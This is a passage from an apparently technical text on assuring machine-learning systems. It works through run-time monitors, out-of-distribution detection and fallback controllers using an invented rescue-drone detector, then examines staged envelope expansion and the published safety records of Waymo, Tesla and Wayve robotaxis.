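Cost also limits the proposal. Ten training images for each of the invented detector's 51,840 combinations would make 518,400 images, each with a volunteer in the right posture in the right season. The service could cover only pairs of factors, or concentrate on the combinations where a missed walker is most likely to die, but either way it would again have to judge which conditions matter.

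The larger gap is that nobody can plan to collect data for a condition missing from the list, such as the misted lens, which has no row in the detector's table. Dietterich accepts that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty, and he treats safety as something organisations have to maintain by monitoring and redesigning a system after it enters service. He adds that general-purpose AI has no defined operational design domain except in narrow applications, which leaves its developers without a list of scenarios to start collecting data for.

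## Detecting and handling departures from the envelope in use

The hypothetical detector's crew could still climb above 120 metres, or rain could start halfway through a search, even though the written envelope excludes both. A *run-time monitor* is a component that checks during use whether a system is inside its envelope or its outputs are acceptable. When it raises an alarm, a *fallback* takes over, which may be a simpler program or a person's decision. For the detector, the fallback is the operator searching the video without boxes.

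With a monitor, the developer can train as broad a detector as the data allow, while the tested claim covers only the cases that the monitor accepts. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) places this requirement on the system's architecture, which must ensure that the learned component receives only inputs from its ODD and from the distribution its developers assumed. The tester then has to test the detector and monitor together, and also measure how often the monitor is wrong.

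### What the monitor gains and costs

Suppose that 5% of the invented detector's cases fall outside its envelope. The detector is wrong on 1% of cases inside the envelope and 20% of those outside, so its overall error rate is 1.95%. The monitor raises an alarm on 90% of cases outside the envelope and a false alarm on 5% of those inside. Assume for now that, within each group, an alarm is equally likely whether the detector would be right or wrong.

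| Share of all cases (invented figures) | Inside | Outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Accepted by the monitor | 90.25% | 0.5% | 90.75% |
| Accepted, and the detector is wrong | 0.90% | 0.10% | 1.00% |
| Sent to the fallback | 4.75% | 4.5% | 9.25% |
| Sent to the fallback, though the detector was right | 4.70% | 3.6% | 8.3% |

The error on accepted cases is 1.00/90.75, or about 1.1%. That is close to the detector's 1% error inside its envelope, so the authority gets nearly the claim it wanted without having to trust that every flight will stay inside. However, the monitor sends 9.25% of cases to the fallback, and for each error it diverts, it also diverts almost nine correct results. These correct results make up 8.3% of all cases. Of that 8.3%, 4.7 percentage points are false alarms inside the envelope, and the other 3.6 are cases outside it that the detector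 would have got right through the generalisation that made a learned system attractive.

The monitor removes about 0.95 percentage points of error from the detector and hands over 9.25% of cases to the fallback, so it reduces the search's total error only if the fallback errs on fewer than about 10% of those cases. If an operator watching plain video misses half of the walkers in those cases, the total error rises from 1.95% to 5.6%. The crew could avoid much of this increase by leaving the detector's boxes on the screen during an alarm, in a different colour, but the operator may then rely on boxes that the tests don't cover.

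The assumption about alarms may be too optimistic, because a condition strange enough to escape the monitor may also make the detector fail completely. If the detector got every departure that the monitor missed wrong, the error on accepted cases would be 1.5% instead of 1.1%. The result also depends on how often the system leaves its envelope.

| Cases outside the envelope | Error with no monitor | Error on accepted cases | Sent to the fallback |
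|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.95% | 1.1% | 9.25% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 1.5% | 22% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 2.8% | 47.5% |

A monitor therefore makes the claim much less sensitive to the operating profile, though the claim still depends on it. The rescue service can watch the alarm rate, because a rise from 9% to 22% over a few weeks would suggest that the mix of conditions has changed, even if nobody yet knows how.

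### Checking measured conditions against the ODD

The simplest monitor compares readings with the limits in the ODD. Its developer finds a sensor or other source for each row of the table, converts the reading into the quantity that the row uses, and specifies what happens when a value goes out of range.

The conversion can take some work. Torens, Jünger and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), in *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023), put a camera-based detector of people on an unmanned aircraft and monitored its ODD in flight. Their extended paper, *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025), describes the design in detail. Their example is an air taxi that must not land if anyone is standing on the landing site. The navigation unit reports height relative to a mathematical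 model of the Earth's surface, but the size of a person in the image depends on height above the ground. The monitor therefore looks up the terrain's elevation on a stored map and subtracts it. The invented rescue drone would need the same correction on a hillside.

Some conditions are hard to sense directly, so the DLR team used position as a substitute. A geofence, a virtual boundary on the map, kept the aircraft over a part of the airfield with a uniform background. Grass, trees, cars and houses would have appeared in the images if the aircraft had flown beyond it. The rescue service could use a map of closed-canopy forest in the same way, as long as somebody keeps it up to date.

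The DLR component ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera tilts of up to 10 degrees either way. In October 2022 the team flew twelve times over an airfield near Cochstedt, with mannequins on the ground. They deliberately broke at least one of these limits on six of the flights. They recorded 6,993 images and labelled a random 587 of them by hand.

| Images | Precision (share of boxes that were right) | Recall (share of mannequins found) |
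|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 74% | 51% |
| Only those inside the ODD | 96% | 87% |

This is good evidence that three or four easily measured quantities can separate conditions in which a detector works from those in which it doesn't. The size of the gain is less informative, because half of the flights were meant to break a limit. In a service that rarely left its ODD, the unfiltered score would start higher and the filter would add less. All the flights also took place at one airfield, and the training data included images from earlier flights with a similar purpose. Even inside the ODD, the detector missed 13% of the mannequins. Torens and colleagues calculated the filtered scores from recorded images and had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the results don't cover a handover in the air.

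A handover takes time, so a monitor has to react before the system reaches the limit. If the rescue drone climbs at 5 metres per second, a warning at 110 metres gives the operator two seconds before the drone leaves the envelope. Torens and colleagues suggest several warning levels for this reason. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a monitor trained to predict from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its ODD.

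This kind of monitor is easy to understand and test, but it can only check the conditions on the list. It accepts the bright morning after a snowfall, which no listed condition excludes. It also accepts the pale jacket on limestone, which is inside the envelope but which the detector still misses.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution monitor compares each input with the training data rather than with a list of conditions. The DLR monitor reduces every image to four numbers: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of visible edge, and entropy, which is low when contrast is low. Experts on machine perception helped to choose these measures.

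1. Calculate the four numbers for every training image.
2. Record their averages **μ** and how they vary together, in a matrix Σ.
3. For a new image with numbers **x**, calculate its distance from the average, known as the Mahalanobis distance:

   *d*(**x**) = √( (**x** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**) )

4. Raise an alarm if *d* exceeds a cut-off beyond which the training images are too sparse to justify trust.

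The matrix matters because two ordinary values can make an unusual pair. Suppose that brighter images of the rescue service's hills usually contain more edges, with a correlation of 0.8. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 1.6. A snowfield that is just as bright but 1.5 standard deviations below average in edges has a distance of 4.7. If the two values follow a bell-shaped distribution, a cut-off of 3.03 would reject the snowfield but only 1% of images like those in training. Separate limits on brightness and edges, each set to pass 99% of training images, would accept the snowfield.

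For its last flight, the DLR team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a damaged camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed, but the edge measure fell to at most 0.01, against at least 0.1 on the other flights, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two sets of images perfectly. Three layers of tape are a severe fault, though, and the result doesn't show what edge values a thin film of mist would produce. The choice of measures also matters, since a monitor using only brightness, saturation and entropy would have missed the tape.

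Many other out-of-distribution monitors use neural networks. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) survey them in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. An autoencoder, for example, learns to compress and rebuild training images, and an image it rebuilds badly is probably unfamiliar. A method that needs less computing raises an alarm when the detector's own confidence score is low. But Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that on unfamiliar data this score is often high even when the detector is wrong. Another option is to train several networks and check whether they disagree, though this takes more computing.

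All these methods need training data that represent the envelope and contain nothing from outside it. They also need a cut-off, and Torens and colleagues describe choosing it as a trade-off between performance and availability. A stricter cut-off rejects more bad images but leaves the crew without boxes more often.

The deeper problem is that a model may handle an unfamiliar input well and fail on one that closely resembles its training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that out-of-distribution detection is at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. For the invented detector, a field of yellow rapeseed might set off the alarm even though a walker stands out clearly against it, while the pale jacket on limestone might not.

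### Limiting what the vehicle can do

Another design restricts the effects of the learned component's outputs rather than its inputs. It places a simple, well-understood controller between the component and the vehicle. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, describes this arrangement. A monitor compares the learned component's outputs with thresholds fixed in advance, and a switch transfers control to a recovery function when those outputs would lead to an unsafe state.

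The best-known example is the X-62A, a modified F-16 flown by the US Air Force Test Pilot School. In September 2023, a learned agent flew it against a human pilot in DARPA's dogfighting programme. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the aircraft has a safety system from the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The school installed new computers for machine learning in 2022 but left this system unchanged. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that every flight test was rated "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying, even though he called the agents "completely unproven".

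This does much to resolve the conflict for flight safety. The safety claim rested on limits and a recovery that testers already understood, so they did not need to know how the agent would behave in every dogfight. They could therefore put a broad learned system in a real aircraft much earlier than tests of the agent alone would have justified. The Department of Defense lists this kind of run-time assurance among its methods for running tests of autonomous systems.

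The Air Force tried a smaller version at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in July 2023. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* reports that engineers set an Osprey MK III, a small unmanned plane, on a flight path that crossed its permitted boundary. Each time the plane neared the boundary, a "watchdog" disengaged the autonomy and sent the plane to a preselected point. The plane made five flights over three days, totalling 2.7 hours.

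The watchdog, which is part of separate software between the autonomy and the aircraft, overrode the autonomy, so Sandboxx is misleading when it credits the plane's AI with the right decision. Five successful flights would be weak statistical evidence for a learned system, since they rule out only failure rates above 45% at 95% confidence. They are more persuasive for a program that compares a position with a line on a map, because engineers can also inspect the rule and predict what it will do. The software containing the watchdog can also feed the autonomy altered data about its surroundings, so testers can stage a dangerous situation without putting the aircraft in one.

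Both examples depend on conditions that a search for a missing walker does not meet. An aircraft's height, speed and attitude are measurable, engineers know which values are dangerous, and there is a safe state, such as steady flight. When a search system misses a walker, it breaks no limit that a simple program can check. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can monitor a system by checking it against redundant observations of its surroundings, but that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks for making those observations. Similarly, the X-62A's limits protect the aircraft from a crash or structural damage but do not ensure that the agent's tactics are good.

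Partial versions are still useful. The rescue drone's autopilot could keep it from climbing above 120 metres or entering a forest, which would prevent some departures before they happen. Its software could also discard a box whose size, at the measured height, implies a person six metres long. Dario and colleagues describe a monitor that checks for implausible sizes and positions, and for objects that suddenly vanish or change label between frames. The last check could catch some missed walkers, but only those the detector had found a moment earlier.

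| Design | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the ODD | A reliable reading for each condition | Conditions missing from the list, and errors inside the envelope |
| Out-of-distribution monitor | Clean training data, informative features and a cut-off | Errors on familiar-looking inputs, and novelty that the features don't register |
| Trusted controller | Measurable limits and a safe state to return to | Wrong answers that break no limit |

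### Handing over without losing the crew

Operators may ignore or switch off a fallback that takes over too often. Sandboxx reports that some F-16 pilots switched off a system that automatically pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground, because it kept reacting to obstacles that weren't there. They came to accept it after its developers improved it and they had more experience with it. About half of the invented detector's alarms are false (4.75 of every 9.25), so an operator would have good reason to doubt them. An operator who learned to ignore the alarms would raise the error rate from 1.1% back towards 1.95%, but the figure in the approval would still be 1.1%.

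Alarms can also switch on and off rapidly. A drone hovering at 119 metres in gusty wind might cross the limit twenty times a minute, and the boxes would appear and disappear each time. Torens and colleagues recommend avoiding such switching and reducing functions gradually where possible. ASTM F3269 leaves the timing and thresholds to the designer, who could require, for example, ten seconds below 115 metres before the boxes return. Torens and colleagues also ask whether a learned component may resume at all after an alarm. Shutting it down for the rest of the flight would be safer, but if small departures occur on most searches, the detector could be unavailable for part of most searches.

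In their design, the pilot always sees the camera image, with a warning light and a count of the images rejected over the last 30 seconds. The count helps the pilot distinguish a single dark frame from a misted lens. A tester should include these alarms in the operator trials, because operators may perform worse after a sudden handover than in a search flown entirely on plain video.

### Testing a monitor against unlisted conditions

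One objection to monitoring is that it moves the problem instead of solving it. The authority now has to trust the monitor to respond to conditions nobody listed, and testing whether it will seems to require examples of those conditions. The objection is weaker for a trusted controller or an altimeter check, because engineers understand how these work. It applies fully to out-of-distribution monitors, especially learned ones.

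The evidence supports the objection. Hodge and colleagues warn that models trained on few or unvaried unfamiliar examples may do well on known kinds of novelty but poorly on unseen ones. They cite a comparison of 20 detection methods in which mislabelled training data clearly reduced performance, in ways that were hard to predict. In another comparison, no method for processing a trained network's outputs was best across all data sets and models. A simple check of the network's highest confidence score did best overall, although that score can be high even when the network is wrong.

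Sinha and colleagues add that researchers have no agreed definition of out-of-distribution data. The claim that a monitor "detects novelty" is therefore too vague for an authority to accept.

Hodge and colleagues reply that developers should set measurable requirements for the monitor at the start, such as a stated false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate. The zero-failure formula requires 29 independent departures, with an alarm on every one, to show at 95% confidence that the invented monitor catches at least 90% of departures. But 29 flights in fog support the claim only for fog. A better test treats each *kind* of departure as one trial. The developer might tune the monitor on fog and dusk, and the tester would then try lying snow, a misted lens, smoke and flooded fields, which the developer hadn't seen. If the monitor caught ten such kinds out of ten, the tester could say at 95% confidence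 only that it would miss fewer than 26% of further kinds, and only if those kinds resembled random draws from the same pool.

Generated data can extend the list of known departures but can't complete it, because it includes only examples that some model could produce. Hodge and colleagues describe methods in which a network creates images at the edge of the training distribution or inserts unfamiliar objects into scenes. People can inspect these images to see what kind of novelty the monitor fails to detect.

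Their other reply is to use several monitors that work differently. They want systems to monitor sensors, context, the model and its outputs, over both short and long periods. For example, the lighting in a warehouse can fail suddenly, while crops around a farm robot grow too slowly for the change to be noticeable in any one image. Dario and colleagues likewise argue that no existing type of monitor covers every threat, and they sort monitors by the threat they address so that designers can choose complementary ones.

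Combining monitors has diminishing returns, however. Suppose the rescue service adds a second monitor with the same rates as the first, and that their misses and false alarms are independent. Together they catch 99% of departures, but the error on accepted cases falls only from 1.10% to 1.01%, because most of the remaining errors occur inside the envelope. The share of cases sent to the fallback rises from 9.25% to 14.2%. Assuming independence is also optimistic for two monitors that look at the same image. The service should prefer a pair like an altimeter check and an image check, which are more likely to fail at different times.

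The replies make a monitor's performance measurable for known departures and reduce the chance that an unknown one gets past every check. They don't give the authority a catch rate for conditions nobody has thought of. The 90% in the invented example applies to a particular mix of departures, which an assurance case should specify.

### Rejecting fewer correct results

More recent work also addresses the waste. Dario and colleagues distinguish out-of-distribution detectors from *out-of-model-scope* monitors, which aim to reject the inputs that a particular model would get wrong, even if they look familiar. Such a monitor may use the network's internal activity or its outputs. The two approaches share many techniques and differ mainly in their goal and in how testers score the result.

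The difference in goal matters a great deal in the running example. Suppose such a monitor catches only half of the invented detector's errors and raises false alarms on 5% of its correct results. The error rate on accepted cases is 1.04%, slightly lower than before, and the monitor discards correct results in 4.9% of all cases instead of 8.3%. It would let the detector work over rapeseed and might stop it over limestone. But training such a monitor requires many labelled errors, and a detector with a 1% error rate produces only about 100 in 10,000 cases. The monitor's catch rate under new conditions is also as uncertain as that of any other learned monitor.

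Sinha and colleagues propose judging the competence of the whole system, not just the model. An unfamiliar pattern in a corner of the image where nobody could be standing does not affect the search, so the search can continue. A small detection error may warrant an alarm just before the crew calls off a search, even if it would not at the start.

A developer can also use another learned component as the fallback. *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, by Torens, Schirmer and Durak, considers an aircraft with two person detectors, one trained on low-altitude images and the other on high-altitude images. Merging them into a single model would mean repeating the most demanding parts of certification. Instead, the method looks at every state the aircraft could reach in the next step and switches on the smallest set of detectors that ensures at least one will be inside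 its own ODD in any of those states. It then passes on the output of a detector whose ODD includes the current state.

The rescue service could use this to pair its daylight detector with a thermal one for clear nights. Each would have its own narrow envelope and tests, and together they would cover 850 of the year's 1,000 planned flight hours instead of 620. The selection is only as reliable as the two ODDs and the model of how conditions can change. It doesn't help when neither detector's ODD holds, so in rain the operator would still be watching the plain video. The service should save those images with the alarms, because it would need them before asking to widen the envelope.

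## Widening the envelope after deployment

After a season of using the detector, the rescue service in the hypothetical example has a log of clear-daylight searches and images from flights on which the monitor raised an alarm. Its crews now want to see the detector's boxes at dusk too. The authority had little evidence about dusk when it first approved the detector. Under a staged approach, the authority approves a narrow use, collects evidence during that use, and extends the approval when the evidence supports it. The service then gives up dusk flying for a year or two instead of permanently. Staged approval only helps if work inside a narrow envelope can produce evidence about a wider one.

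### Expanding step by step

Flight testers have long widened an aircraft's envelope in stages. O'Connor, a former US Air Force flight test engineer, describes the practice in *The Right Stuff for AI*. Testers begin in the "heart of the envelope", where they have the most confidence in the design. A new aircraft taxis slowly, then fast, and its first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit and a landing. Later flights become gradually more demanding, until the aircraft has flown safely at the limits of its design. The results determine the operating limits for ordinary crews.

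Small steps protect an aircraft because a slight surprise at one speed is usually a warning about the next. They protect an AI system less because, as O'Connor accepts, it may behave badly even when it is well inside its envelope. Some conditions also can't be changed in small steps. The detector's tester can raise the drone by ten metres at a time, but there is no obvious way to move gradually from bare rock to bracken.

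Porter and colleagues propose *graded autonomy with limited capability fielding* for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. They model it on the training of hospital doctors. Developers train all of a system's skills at the start, but testers certify only the least risky skill that is useful, for use under supervision. While the system does this work, it also records what it would have done with its unapproved skills. Evaluators use these *shadow decisions* to judge whether to reduce supervision or allow a riskier task.

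In one proposed example, testers first certify an autonomous fighter for reconnaissance only. On those flights, it records when it would have jammed enemy equipment. If the record is good, the next approval allows jamming, but a person has to agree to each use. Unlike in ordinary incremental fielding, the jamming software is already finished and lacks only approval, so the recorded decisions come from the same software that the authority will be asked to approve.

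For the invented detector, the two methods combine into four steps.

1. **Entry evidence.** The tester stages dusk trials with volunteers. The detector also runs silently on real dusk flights, storing its boxes while the operator searches the plain video.
2. **Limited release.** Two experienced crews see the boxes at dusk, in dry weather and below 60 metres, while a second person watches the plain video.
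3. **Stopping rule.** Before the release begins, the authority writes down which results would end it early and which would count as success.
4. **New claim.** The extended approval names dusk, the height limit and the software version, and cites only the evidence that applies to them.

O'Connor describes no formal stopping rule, and Porter and colleagues leave the decision to evaluators. A statistical test can provide one. Suppose the authority will accept dusk flying if the detector misses fewer than 10% of walkers, at 95% confidence. A run of 29 independent trials without a miss would be enough, as would 46 trials with one miss, 61 with two or 76 with three. But if a service checks its results after 29 trials, and again after 46, 61 and 76 if it has not yet passed, a detector that misses exactly 10% of walkers has four chances to pass, and would do so about 10% of the time instead of 5%.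 The authority should fix the number of trials in advance or set a stricter standard for each check. If the detector really misses 6% at dusk, about 300 trials are needed under Wiesbrock's second formula, with the same risks as before.

Stopping early to prevent harm needs a separate rule. If the authority ends the release at the third miss among the first 15 walkers, it has about a 60% chance of stopping a detector that misses 20% of walkers, and about a 6% chance of wrongly stopping one that misses 6%.

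Shadow running may miss the hardest cases, because the service can score the silent detector only on walkers who are eventually found. It is also limited in driving. If the shadow system would have turned left but the driver turned right, the record doesn't show what would have happened after the left turn. Shadow running is therefore better suited to single judgements, such as where to draw a box, than to long sequences of actions.

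### Which evidence carries over

Some of the evidence for the old envelope remains valid when the envelope grows. The amount depends on whether the developer also changes the model.

| Evidence | Wider envelope, same version | Same envelope, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates in the old conditions | Carry over while those conditions stay the same | Measure again |
| Error rates in the new conditions | Measure for the first time | Not needed |
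| Share of boxes that are right | Recalculate for the new mix, then check | Measure again |
| Monitor's catch and false-alarm rates | Measure in the new conditions | Measure again if the monitor depends on the model |
| Operator's performance | Measure if workload or visibility changes | Measure again if the boxes behave differently |
| Limits in simple code, such as maximum height | Carry over | Carry over if that code is unchanged |

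The share of boxes that are correct can change even if the detector responds to each scene exactly as before. Porter and colleagues illustrate this with a system that warns of mined routes. 69% of its warnings are correct when one route in ten is mined, but 17% when one in a hundred is. If the rescue service extends its searches to a region with far fewer walkers per hour of flying, a larger share of the boxes will be false, and operators may start to ignore the boxes.

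Widening the envelope takes the least work when the model doesn't change. If the developer retrains the detector on dusk images, it may improve at dusk but get worse in daylight, so the tester has to repeat the daylight tests as well, which engineers call *regression testing*. Porter and colleagues recommend measuring how much time, money and data a system needs to acquire a new skill without losing old ones. A tester could give developers a fixed amount of each and measure how well the system performs at the end. An authority that expects to widen an envelope several times would benefit from having this measurement before it buys the system.

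### Waymo's extension by city

Automated driving provides the most evidence about staged expansion. Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, opens cities in stages. In July 2026 it was preparing to remove human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). Employees would ride first (Báo Hà Tĩnh, *Waymo mở rộng xe tự lái hoàn toàn tại bốn thành phố*).

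In September Waymo began inviting members of the public in San Diego, Tampa and Denver. RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026) puts the service at 14 US cities and more than 4,000 vehicles after that launch. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on 14 October that anyone in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio could hail a car. Later that month the company added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

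The published safety data cover a smaller area. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas up to June 2026. The table compares crashes in which anyone reported an injury.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
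| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The human figures come from police reports in the same counties. Waymo raises them to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police, and weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Overall, it calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The second figure implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

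An authority considering a sixth city can learn more from the columns of rates than from the percentages. The human rate varies by a factor of 3.4 between areas, but Waymo's varies by a factor of only about 1.7. This suggests that Waymo's performance carries over fairly well between cities of this kind. However, the sample is only five areas. If a sixth were like a random draw from the same pool, it would have a one-in-six chance of being the worst of the six.

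The data can confirm ordinary injury rates in a new city much sooner than serious ones. Waymo would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is lower than the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A car no safer than a human driver would have had none about 15% of the time.

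The published comparison doesn't support every kind of extension. Its human benchmark excludes freeways, which Waymo opened to public riders in three areas in November 2025. The comparison also includes no appreciable snowfall, so its 271 million miles are weak evidence of how the cars would perform in a Denver winter. Waymo's cars in Denver are all Ojai minivans with its sixth-generation system, so the miles its Jaguars drove elsewhere are evidence about a different vehicle.

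Independent critics doubt the comparison. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human one. Waymo concedes that its adjustment for location does not account for time of day. It publishes the underlying data, and its methods have passed peer review, although its own staff helped write the papers. Zipper is right that the trips are not matched, but the mismatch would have to inflate the human rate more than fivefold to explain the whole difference in injury crashes.

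### When to test again or pull back

Crash rates also leave out some failures. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin that had their red lights flashing and stop signs out. The fix reached the whole fleet by November. A year later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether it had worked, because most of the incidents came after the repair date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that 2,895 vehicles are under review.

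A self-driving car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child does not appear in an injury table. The stopping rule for a release should therefore count broken traffic rules as well as crashes. A fix should also trigger new tests on buses and streets that the developer did not use to design it.

Flooding exposed another problem. Waymo began taking selected riders in San Antonio in February 2026, according to WLRN's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026). On 20 April an empty car there drove into standing water on a road with a 40 mph limit, and the water carried it into a creek. The system had recognised the hazard and slowed down, but its design allowed it to continue, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Better detection alone would not have helped, because the fault was in how the car responded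 to a hazard it had already detected.

Waymo narrowed the envelope the same day by tightening weather restrictions and changing its maps, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports. It later filed a recall covering 3,791 vehicles. It also suspended service in San Antonio. By October the service was open to everyone in the city.

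This is how a staged approach should respond to a failure. Reducing the envelope within a day limits the harm while engineers work on a permanent repair. However, the recall covered both generations of the system in every city, so the weakness had probably been present in places where it had not yet rained hard enough to cause an incident. An incident in one city should trigger tests of the same condition in all of them.

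Growth in the fleet can also make an envelope too wide, even if no car enters a new condition. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at junctions without working signals and sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do. So many requests arrived at once that the staff could not keep up, and stalled cars added to the gridlock, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026). A test of one car at one such junction would have shown that the fallback worked. The tester has to repeat the test with as many simultaneous requests as a city-wide failure could produce, and again when the fleet grows.

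The rescue service would face a small version of this if it bought ten drones but kept one experienced operator to deal with alarms. For its detector, the authority could list these triggers for retesting:

- a new version of the model, camera or operator's display
- a repair to an earlier fault
- a new region, season or type of search
- a lasting rise in the alarm rate
- more drones per operator
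- any serious miss in a condition that the envelope permits

### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla and the British company Wayve each want one driving system that can handle streets nobody has specially prepared. Wayve (2026) advertises a worldwide road trip as a test of its system's generalisation. Owners across North America can use Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but they have to watch the road and take over when necessary. If this strategy succeeds, a new city will need less engineering, but it will still need evidence. Both companies' taxi services operate in far fewer places than the companies want their systems to drive in.

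Tesla launched its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. By September 2026, according to the enthusiast site Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026), the service ran in six cities in Texas and Florida, mostly without monitors. Cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had monitors because of California's permit rules. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026), which summarises the motoring site Electrek, reports that the driverless rides take place mainly in limited areas, at low speeds and away from highways.

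Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) summarises the company's safety report. The report covers 3.1 million miles driven with no employee on board between 22 January and 18 October 2026, about two-thirds of them in Austin. Tesla reports no injuries, no airbag deployments, and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It also estimates how many such events human drivers would have caused over the same distance.

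| Event | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Chance of none if the robotaxi were no safer |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with an injury | 9.1 | About 1 in 9,000 |
| Collision with an airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | 59% |

The last column assumes that crashes occur independently at the rate Tesla estimates for human drivers. If that estimate is fair, 3.1 million miles provide good evidence about injuries overall but almost none about pedestrians and cyclists. Only 113,000 of the miles were in rain. Human drivers would cause about one injury collision in three times that distance, so a record of no injury collisions in rain does not show that the service is safe in those conditions.

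Tesla and Waymo also count injuries differently. Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. Its report excludes a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. Waymo's figures would include a crash like this if its car was in traffic, so the two rates are not comparable, even though both describe driverless miles. To Tesla's credit, it includes collisions in which a remote operator was helping or controlling the car.

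If a person can drive the car remotely, the authority needs to know how often that happens and how well the person drives. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin while remote operators were driving, one into a fence and one into a barricade. Both cars had a safety monitor on board. Part of the benefit is also lost if cars are scarce. Engadget cites a Reuters reporter who spent nearly two hours on a trip of about five miles in Dallas.

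In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs (2026) exaggerates the difference by comparing nine Robotaxi crashes in about 500,000 miles in 2025 with a human average of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. Tesla's reports include minor contacts that no human driver would report to the police. Across the 43 Robotaxi reports later available, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph, according to UA.News. However, monitors were on board during the 2025 miles and may have prevented other crashes. NHTSA is separately examining reports that Tesla's cars exceeded speed limits near schools, although nobody was hurt, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

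### Why supervised miles are different

Tesla has far more data from owners who supervise the system themselves. O'Kane (2025), in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, reports the company's claim of about five million miles per major collision in North America. Tesla considers manually driven Teslas the best comparison, because the vehicles and recording equipment are the same. To calculate a national average, it divides total miles driven by the official estimate of vehicles involved in tow-away crashes, which it acknowledges requires unavoidable assumptions. For example, the official data don't separate highways from other roads, so Tesla uses the split from its own fleet.

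These figures measure the software and an attentive driver together. Suppose that one system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of them. Another makes one every 100,000 miles, but its driver has grown less attentive and catches 90%. Both have one collision per million miles with their drivers, but without them the first would have 100 and the second ten. The supervised collision rate therefore can't support a claim about driverless use.

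A licensed driver supervises every car in Wayve's public service. The service started with Uber in London on 3 September 2026, under a one-year trial of up to 15 cars that may travel anywhere in the city except its airports, as Nordqvist (2026) explains in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*. During a demonstration two days before the launch, the operator briefly took control at a junction near Big Ben, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. The companies gave no date for removing the drivers.

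Kaity Fischer of Wayve told CNN that the supervised rides would help the company build a safety case for unsupervised ones, and said of autonomous vehicles in general that "the stats speak for themselves" (Ziady, 2026, *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London*). Statistics from Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix cannot show how safe a different system is in London. Ziady also cites a CNN investigation that found Waymo cars running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic.

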